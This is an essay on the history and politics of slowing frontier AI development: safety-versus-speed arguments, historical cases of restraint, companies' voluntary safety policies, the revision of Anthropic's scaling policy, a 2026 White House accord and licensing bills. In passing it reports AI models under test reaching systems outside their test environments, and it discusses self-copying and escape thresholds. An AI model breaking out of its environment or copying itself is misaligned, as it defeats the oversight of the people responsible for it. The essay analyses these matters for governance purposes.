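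Grace's argument works well when a rival would hold back if you did, and Alexander's works well when the rival has already decided to build regardless. *The Hopium Wars*, a later essay that also calls the contest a "suicide race", adds that the two cases are connected, because China will almost certainly sprint for powerful AI if the West does.

Grace also built a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, an unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety gives up any chance of winning. That player should still do so, because half the benefit of the safety research passes to the rival, who then wins with a safer AI. This result depends on the rival using the research. Grace called her models flawed and concluded only that the right speed is far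 from obvious.

Alexander later argued that America could adopt safety rules without losing its lead. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he estimated that America had about ten times as much compute as China and that safety regulation would add no more than 1 or 2 percent to training costs. If those figures are right, a developer could easily afford tests and audits. But they are of little use in judging a halt of several years, which would cost much more than 2 percent.

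### Friends in the companies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected any attempt to regulate AI to fail because scientific progress cures diseases and creates jobs. He thought trying would also make AI researchers see safety people as enemies. Others described campaigning as "defecting" against colleagues. Grace objected to the word because it implied that safety people owed the companies silence and were owed nothing in return. Many AI researchers also believed the danger was real, so a push for caution could be in their interest. And people outside the AI safety community could campaign without damaging its friendships with AI researchers.

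Even without the moral language, the practical worry remains that a company that feels attacked could stop sharing information or ignore its safety staff. In 2022, before any government had much power over AI, safety researchers' influence came mostly from their access to developers. Grace granted that the companies might punish campaigners. The companies' conduct the next year suggests that the risk was smaller than Byrnes feared. The heads of three leading developers signed a public warning about extinction two months after the signatories of an open letter had asked them to stop training larger models, although they may have signed because the warning didn't require them to do anything.

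### A double standard of ambition

Grace's strongest complaint was that people in the community treated technical difficulty as a reason to work harder but political difficulty as a reason to stop. Some had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. When that proved hard, they dismissed the alternative of persuading people not to build dangerous AI, because it would mean coordinating too many of them. If Yudkowsky had treated alignment that way in 2005, she wrote, he would have given up.

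A defender of the old priorities can say that technical research and legislation differ in more than difficulty. As Yudkowsky had argued in 2008, a few gifted people can solve a technical problem, while a law needs a majority. A clumsy campaign can also turn legislators against the whole subject, whereas a failed line of research wastes the researchers' time. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, added that he had limited time and thought he could do more good by improving alignment techniques.

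There was also evidence that governments ignore dangers of this kind. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked why anyone expected them to act together against AI when they had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The risk is easy to explain, the research has no mass following, and a pandemic had just killed millions. The best reply in 2022 was that the US government had taken a costly and unprecedented step on AI with its chip export controls. But a government that wants to stay ahead of China may be less willing to restrain its own companies.

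These answers are reasons to score political work low, but not to leave it unscored. If both routes are unlikely to succeed, choosing between them means comparing two small probabilities, and few people had tried to estimate the one for political work.

### Technologies the world has held back

Many people thought it futile to resist a profitable technology. Grace replied that societies often do, and that concern about safety or ethics had slowed nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning, among other technologies. She also doubted that economic pressure is as strong as people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

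Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, had collected similar cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because unbuilt weapons are much less well known than those that were built.

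Maas's survey is best treated as a list of leads, since he counted about 160 candidate cases and said that many needed much more analysis. It is hard to establish why each technology stalled. For example, electric cars lost the American market early in the twentieth century. Maas cites the idea that buyers found petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries explain the loss at least as well. If a technology failed because it worked poorly, its failure isn't evidence that people can resist a technology that works well.

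In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers publicly called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with safety precautions graded by risk, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976. Grace describes the episode correctly, and it resembles AI in some ways, since the researchers themselves raised the alarm about a danger nobody had observed. But the halt was short and covered only some experiments, and the authorities relaxed the guidelines within a few years as the work proved safer than feared. The NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants. Most frontier AI development isn't publicly funded, so no public body has that power over it.

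**Human cloning.** The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, and no one has credibly reported a cloned baby. Grace suggests that countries reached similar rules without explicit coordination. That is mostly right, although a 1998 Council of Europe protocol binds the states that ratified it. She adds that genetic changes to people could make a country more competitive, yet China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of human embryos that became babies. The parallel with AI is weaker than it looks, because a better AI model can earn money within weeks of release, while a country that cloned its best engineers would wait more than twenty years for any return. Most people also find the idea of cloning humans repellent.

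Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states pursued or considered, and most ended without a bomb. This is the best evidence that states can give up something of great strategic value. However, nine states have nuclear weapons today, and the largest arsenals grew for decades while other countries held back. The world has survived nine nuclear powers so far, but the same rate of success would not be enough if a single unaligned AI could cause a global catastrophe.

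Maas finds that states and companies held back more easily when a technology had a long and uncertain path to completion with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He concludes that AI has these features weakly or not at all. He still considers restraint worth studying as a backup, partly because it has had so many different causes, from treaty commitments to quarrels between ministries.

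One of his cases is about AI. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. One agency's budget decision could then redirect much of the field. Private investors now fund most of the field, so a government that wanted the same effect would have to restrict how companies spend their own money.

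### Coordination without a world government

Grace pointed out that worldwide coordination can be simpler than a treaty that every party is tempted to break, which is what people who called it impossible usually had in mind. For example, almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody wants to, and even people who admire Victorian dress rarely wear it in the street, because others would find it odd. If AI is likely to kill its makers along with everyone else, accurate information about that danger could achieve much of what a treaty would. Countries with similar fears might also pass similar laws without negotiating, much as they did on cloning.

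Sand is a convenient example because a little of it does nobody any good, whereas a slightly better AI usually benefits its maker a lot. Each small improvement brings in customers without causing a disaster, and nobody knows which improvement would be one too many. Well-informed developers can agree that going too far would be disastrous and still disagree about whether the next improvement would do so. If 99 of them stop and the most optimistic one continues, good information has not been enough, and somebody has to be able to stop that developer. Social pressure may reduce the number of companies a regulator must restrain, but a regulator is still needed.

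Grace also thought a campaign might not need to convince many people. She guessed that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. She returned to this idea in April 2026, in *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026). Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran four of the leading developers, had all said that AI posed a huge risk. They were also rich, powerful and skilled at getting their way. She asked what would prevent them from pausing if they decided to do it together. They would need China's leader too, but she saw no sign that they had tried very hard to reach him.

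Her question puts the burden on people who both warn of the danger and build the technology, but it doesn't show that the problem is easy. Investors can replace a chief executive who gives up revenue, and if four companies pause, a fifth gains an advantage. The executives may also think the risk is worth taking if they are the ones in charge. Several of them called for slower development that September, but each company remained free to continue.

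### Delays that are only partial

Grace noticed that people often treated any obstacle to slowing AI as decisive. They dismissed a delay as worthless if it couldn't last forever, and a regulation if it would miss some dangerous projects. She thought even a year or two could matter a great deal, because safety research would continue, relations between governments might improve, and the public might change its mind, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay, makes the related point that time remains valuable even if AI systems do most of the safety research, because they need time to do it too.

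Shah answered that a partial delay can be worse than none. Suppose a rule stops developers from training larger models for three years, while chips get cheaper and researchers find more efficient algorithms. If these improvements together double what a given budget can achieve each year, the same money will achieve eight times as much by the time the rule ends. Specialists call this build-up an overhang. Developers can then jump straight to a far more capable system without learning from the ones in between, and more groups can afford to build something dangerous.

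The severity of the overhang depends on what the rule restricts. Under a ban on large training runs, chip production and algorithm research could continue, so the build-up would too. Restricting chip production, which was on Grace's list of options, would slow part of it. Lower demand would also slow it somewhat, since chip makers invest less when they expect fewer buyers. The most dangerous feature of Shah's case is that the restriction ends abruptly. A regulator could reduce the jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Grace had listed smoother progress as a plausible reason to go fast, but said this consideration could favor going either faster or slower.

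His second objection was that rules would mainly bind careful developers. Public alarm might lead to limits on companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence and employ safety teams, while a less careful company could avoid the limits by calling its product a "tool". This is a good argument against rules that depend on how a company describes itself, or on promises that only conscientious companies make. It is weaker against a compute threshold like the one in SB 53, because the name a company gives a model doesn't change how much compute it uses. Even then, a careful company will obey the spirit of the rule while a careless one looks for loopholes, so the regulator has to inspect.

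Grace was less convincing about badly designed rules. She argued that officials needn't understand AI to slow it down, because regulations often slow things by accident. But a rule that slows everything at random will also slow safety research. Regulation can also hold back the useful applications of a technology more than the dangerous ones. Public opposition and heavy regulation held back nuclear power stations in several countries, while governments went on building warheads.

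### The "buying time" exchange

Like Grace, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in 2022 for more effort to slow AI. They had stopped urging every technically able person to work on alignment. They estimated that 80 percent of alignment researchers were trying to solve the problem directly, and proposed that half do so and the other half try to delay dangerous AI. Among people who recruited and organised for the community, they wanted the share working on delay to rise from about 10 percent to 30.

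They argued that if the best alignment researchers are 50 or 100 times as productive as an average one, an average researcher may do more good by giving the best ones longer to work. They considered the time just before very powerful AI arrives the most valuable, because there would be more researchers by then and AI assistants might make a year of work as productive as five to ten years today. They roughly estimated that one hour spent buying time would produce the equivalent of 1.5 to 5 hours of research.

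A small delay would be enough to produce that return. If 300 people work on alignment, a year of work by one of them would have to delay dangerous AI by about two to six days. Nobody knew whether an average researcher could achieve that, or how often trying would speed AI up instead.

Larsen and colleagues planned to slow AI development mostly by persuasion. They suggested meetings with staff of AI companies, papers that demonstrate safety problems in real systems, and tests that might convince a developer to delay a dangerous model. Their follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, listed more such projects. They acknowledged having little experience with governments. So even people who wanted delay in 2022 put much of their effort into getting developers to slow down voluntarily.

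Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Larsen and colleagues that the world would get worse if many people took their advice. He thought a community organised around political action would soon lose its ability to think clearly, and that campaigners would be tempted to exaggerate or lie. He also thought warnings about how powerful AI would become might attract people who wanted a share of that power, and that vague concern about safety could turn into a fight over who controls AI. He supported some attempts to buy time and considered making them himself, but the prospect of 10,000 people doing so terrified him.

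Shah had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on AI alignment, and only two gave one that he did not find clearly flawed. He guessed that about 50 people in the world could make a case without clear flaws. He therefore thought mass outreach would spread bad arguments, and that the best hope would be for false beliefs to happen to make people usefully cautious. He advised people who wanted to influence AI companies to join their safety and governance teams.

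The test measured what satisfies an expert who knows the objections. A senator or a voter may need to hear only that building something smarter than people could be dangerous. Grace reported little trouble making that point to strangers, including taxi drivers, though her sample was no better than Shah's. Shah's case was stronger for legislation, where a mistaken idea of the danger can lead to a useless rule. Habryka's fear of dishonesty also applies to work inside a company, since an employee who wants to keep a say in decisions has reasons to stay quiet.

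### 2023: two statements and a change of course

OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's essay appeared. A LessWrong reviewer later recalled that slowing AI became a much more common goal around that time and judged the essay very influential, but the essay's effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT's release.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter in which it asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

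The Center for AI Safety published the second statement that May. Its single sentence began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. It made the subject respectable for officials who might have dismissed it a year earlier. It named no policy, so people who disagreed about legislation could all sign it.

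The sharpest change came at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, which had preferred technical work for most of its history. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Until governments were willing to do that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later.

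MIRI had become less hopeful about alignment research and more hopeful about policy. It had already said in 2020 that its main research push had largely failed, and it did not expect the rest of the field to solve alignment in time. GPT-4 was more capable than some MIRI staff had expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers were more receptive than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was *Time*'s most-read page for a week. Majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI by asking participants for their estimates of the chance of doom.

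Grace had asked for this comparison between two unlikely routes, the political and the technical. MIRI still thought its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed worse. The evidence for political success was thin, because interest from readers and senators did not amount to votes for a moratorium. The evidence against technical success was also open to challenge. One commenter replied that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, so their failure did not prove much about what others might achieve.

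Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in the announcement. She thought research was what MIRI did best, and that regulators would need better ways to measure safety before they could write good rules. She expected more from influencing decisions inside AI companies than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years. California passed SB 53 within two years, but its fines are small, so it is debatable whether the law counts as substantial.

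People in the wider field drew different lessons. In 2024 Euan McLean published *Big Picture AI Safety*, a series based on interviews with 17 experts. When he asked about the movement's mistakes, some said it had ignored policy as a route to safety, and others named the campaign for a pause. Interviewees also criticised the movement's reliance on theoretical arguments, its insularity and its support for the leading AI companies. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each view was, but they show that someone could regret the neglect of politics without thinking the movement should have asked for a pause.

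## 2023 to 2026: the companies' voluntary promises and how they were kept

By the time MIRI turned to policy in 2024, AI companies had already begun making public promises. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

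The companies agreed to practise red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They promised to guard their model weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-made sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to study how AI could harm society and to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

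Many of the promises were too vague to check. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, ask what would count as enough progress on "advancing privacy" or "protecting children". The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and nobody was responsible for monitoring the companies.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, promised to develop frameworks for managing severe risks. Two years later, Mistral and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) still had not published one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

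### How a frontier safety policy works

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar ones, by the count of Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The original idea was a chain of if-then commitments, which worked roughly like this for biological weapons:

1. **Threshold.** The policy names a capability that would make a model much more dangerous. One example is being able to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
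2. **Test.** Anthropic checks how close its models are. From October 2024 a full assessment was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, or after six months of improvements to a trained model.
3. **Safeguards.** A model that reaches the threshold needs a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and stronger security against theft of the weights.
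4. **Pause.** If the protections aren't ready, development waits. The original policy required Anthropic to stop training more powerful models if its safety work fell behind, in a clause that PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes.

Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, and that some other companies added similar ones for biological weapons. This is the best evidence that a voluntary policy changed what a developer did, although it comes from the developer itself.

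The second step was the hardest. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added the protections as a precaution. That was reasonable while the protections were manageable, but it would have been much harder to do if the required precaution had been a pause.

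Anthropic also changed its rules after adopting them. Its policy originally required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that reaching the threshold it had set for this ability didn't justify those safeguards and should prompt further testing instead. The new judgement may well have been better, but no outsider had to approve it.

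### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

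Some points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Scores were lower on promises that opened companies to scrutiny. Companies averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

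The companies' lowest average score was for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give it as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, entirely because Palantir has a zero in the text and full marks in the table. Either figure is hard to interpret, because describing security in detail could help thieves. A zero could mean that a company's security is weak or that it sensibly kept the details private.

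The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The gap may reflect the nature of the commitments as much as the companies' conduct, since a promise to guard model weights barely applies to a company that mostly uses models built by others. The study also had no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether a company changed its behaviour or was already doing what it promised.

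SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates the safety policies themselves on how a company identifies and reduces risks, whether it sets measurable limits, and who is responsible. Its highest rating is 35 percent, for Anthropic, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that presses policymakers to act on AI risk. A company that combined the best practices of all its competitors would score 59 percent. Anthropic could gain 24 points by copying what others already do, while the remaining 41 points are for practices that no company has adopted. The ratings depend on SaferAI's view of what a perfect policy contains. They also measure only the quality of a promise, so a company could earn a high rating and then break its policy.

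The Future of Life Institute combines both approaches. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The two most relevant areas here are "safety frameworks", which covers the companies' policies, and "existential safety", which covers their preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

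| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Public documents are good evidence of companies' written rules, and the reviewers found specific gaps in those rules. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group that advises them on safety. Google DeepMind has not made clear who could halt a release if its executives wanted to go ahead. xAI's policy does not link crossing a threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI also disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testing finished, which left the risks of internal use largely unexamined.

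Documents are much weaker evidence about what happens inside a company. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure and has to assume the companies' reports are true. It could not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. A developer can also improve its score by publishing more, without becoming any safer.

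The institute campaigns on AI as well as grading companies. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the latest edition added two indicators and a new reviewer, so small changes, such as OpenAI's fall from C+ to C, mean little. The broad order is more reliable, since Wang and colleagues also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top, using a different method and a different list of promises.

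### Anthropic drops its pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy, which had received the best marks of any company's. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's existing protections stayed in the first group, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the model weights moved to the second. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards weren't ready.

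Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments that a model had become dangerous. Politics in Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth. No single company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place by itself. RAND, a research organisation, had found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

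Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that if one developer stops to add safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research on leading models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point to *TIME*, questioning whether unilateral commitments made sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced an expensive pause.

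Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The policy defines this as a model that could fit two years of AI research progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. First, if Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. Second, if every competitor with such a model can already make that case and Anthropic cannot, it will wait until it can.

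The first rule resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. Neither rule applies when several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which is when a pause would matter most.

The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund, who work at the governance centre GovAI, think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pledge was binding.

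They disliked the rewrite at first but came to support it on balance. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed its new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it is going ahead despite the risks. The reports cover the models on sale as well as the most dangerous ones used only inside the company. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

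Williams and Freund also point out that a company which believes only collective rules can work should campaign harder for them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had earlier devised Open Philanthropy's test for choosing causes, had written that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Doubts about politics, which had helped keep the funder away from legislation, now helped justify Anthropic's weaker promise. Anthropic's announcement was less gloomy, describing effective government action as achievable but slow.

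The pledge had never required Anthropic to pause. Anthropic said that it had put the ASL-3 protections in place at a reasonable cost, and that the situation it feared, in which one careful developer stops while the others race ahead, had not yet arisen. It kept the promise while that was manageable and withdrew the most demanding part before it had to be met. A company that expects to break a promise should say so early, but nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the original terms.

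According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. One of its reviewers blamed Anthropic for undermining everyone's policies, though the institute's index doesn't show which company influenced which. Between 2024 and 2026, all four developers also reversed bans on military use of their models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

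By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support slowing down or pausing AI development, but no company had offered to go first. Their support depended on leading companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that everyone could verify.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is two pages long. It has four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. It pays special attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and must make sure its models do not break into other systems.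 An internal team and an outside auditor check that these controls work, and a board committee receives everyone's reports and sees that problems are fixed.

The ban on unintended hacking was clearly a response to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments.

The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should check the companies, but it doesn't specify what the auditors would have to find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single testing method. Two auditors could therefore use different tests and reach opposite conclusions about similar models. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

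The accord creates no legal duty, so no court or agency can enforce it. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the report goes to a committee of the company's own directors, and nobody outside the company can make them act on it. Trump called the accord morally binding. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

AP reported that by early December members of Congress were considering bills to require incident reports and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models. Its account mentions no audit conducted or board committee formed under the accord, although a company could have done either without announcing it.

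### Which promises became law

The best argument for voluntary promises is that companies can make them quickly. Anthropic published its policy two months after the first White House commitments, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few more months. California did not pass SB 53 until 2025, and Congress had still not passed a comparable law in December 2026.

Developers also know things that legislators don't, including which tests work. A 2023 statute that copied Anthropic's first policy would have written into law a trigger for self-copying models that Anthropic dropped a year later. A company can correct such a mistake in weeks, but it can remove a good rule just as quickly. Anthropic issued three more versions of its policy between April and May 2026, according to its list of versions.

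Promises can also serve as drafts for later law, and they have done so fairly well. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to write and publish policies on catastrophic risk, which a few companies first did voluntarily. Williams and Freund consider the companies' policies a foundation for these laws. They also find that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information as the regular reports that California and the EU's code of practice call for.

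The prospect of a legal duty seems, in turn, to have encouraged companies to write more down. As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller policies, though many of the limits in them still lacked numbers and some had no independent audit. During the same months, several of these companies were withdrawing their pledges to pause.

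The promises to publish a policy and report on it were easier to keep than the promise to stop. SB 53 did not make that last promise a legal duty, because it sets no level of danger at which a developer must pause.

The law fines a company for breaking its published framework. Anthropic complies with these laws through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. The fine may therefore not apply to a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. Under this arrangement, a company can promise more than the law requires without risking a penalty, but it can also withdraw the extra promises.

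## 2023 to 2026: licences, limits on computing power and agreements between states

California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but the developer doesn't need a licence from the state to train or release a model. Governments already require licences for new drugs, aircraft and banks. In 2023, OpenAI called for licences for the most powerful AI models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

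### Who would need a licence, and what they would have to show

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers. It described two kinds of licence. One was a deployment licence, which a developer would need before releasing a model widely and would keep only while it met a set of safety standards. The developer and outside experts would test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons, and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. The results would determine how freely the developer could release the model, and the developer would repeat the assessment if it learned something new after release.

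A development licence would apply earlier. Before starting a training run, a developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of the run.

Anderljung and colleagues didn't settle which agency should decide, and they acknowledged that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law. They thought licensing might be too great a burden for the AI systems of 2023, and would be justified only if models began to threaten large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. The public was less cautious in two polls they cite. In January 2022, 52 percent of Americans supported advance approval of certain AI systems, and 70 percent did in the later poll.

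Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing in a short outline in September 2023. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, published a full model bill in April 2024 for members of Congress to borrow from. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi went through the bill section by section. The group issued a narrower version a year later, summarised in Center for AI Policy (2025).

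| | Anderljung and colleagues | 2024 model bill | 2025 model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Developers of models that could be severely dangerous, identified at first by very high training compute | Developers of "high-concern" systems, which are near the frontier or have a capability that threatens security | Developers of general-purpose AI that spend at least $1 billion on training |
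| What they must show | Compliance with safety standards | Plans for security, testing, monitoring and shutdown, scored against a list of criteria | An independent auditor's finding that the safeguards are adequate |
| Who decides | A regulator, not named | Three randomly chosen officials of a new agency, within 60 days | A new federal office, which can demand more safeguards |
| After a refusal | The developer may not go ahead | Appeal to a board, then to the courts; 10 to 25 years in prison for knowingly training anyway | No permit to deploy |

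The 2024 bill divided AI systems into tiers. A system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would normally face no restrictions. Above that level, a developer would register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any of several listed benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and apply for permits as a high-concern developer. The developer would need separate permits to assemble the hardware, train the model, possess its weights and deploy it. Makers of narrow systems, such as weather forecasting tools, could use a form shorter than two pages.

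Applicants for a training permit would have to predict what the model would be able to do. They would also need a plan to halt the run if the model departed from the prediction, and protection against the model escaping. The prediction requirement was demanding because developers can't forecast particular abilities very well. If an honest forecast turned out wrong, the regulator would at least learn that something unexpected had happened.

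The penalties were inconsistent. Training after being refused a permit was a felony, but using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for one was a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in prison. As thezvi pointed out, a developer expecting a refusal would do better not to apply. Congress could fix this by making the two penalties equal.

The bill also gave developers more ways to appeal than it gave the public to challenge a mistaken approval. A developer that lost before the panel could appeal to the board and then to the courts. The bill did, however, let a second official inside the agency contest decisions that were not cautious enough.

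### Objections to licensing, and some replies

Licensing can protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and testing teams that newcomers can't. It was reasonable to be suspicious when OpenAI supported licences and its employees helped design them. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies for smaller developers. A high threshold deals with the problem more directly. The $1 billion threshold in the 2025 bill would have exempted nearly every start-up, and a company that spends that much on training can afford an audit.

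Officials can still favour some companies above a threshold over others. The 2024 bill required the panel to consider an applicant's reputation and resources, so a developer could meet every technical requirement and still be refused. thezvi feared that an administration might use this against a company it disliked, but also saw why the drafters wanted discretion. If the regulator must approve anyone who satisfies the written rules, a careless developer will look for ways around them, so the rules have to be stricter for everyone.

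Regulators may also know too little to judge what developers tell them. The 2024 bill let the agency hire quickly and pay up to 150 percent of normal government salaries for many posts. It also barred anyone who had worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years from a senior position. This would make officials less likely to favour a former employer but exclude many of the people who understand the technology best. The 2025 version gave more of the technical work to independent auditors, which helps only if the auditors are competent and don't depend on the companies they examine.

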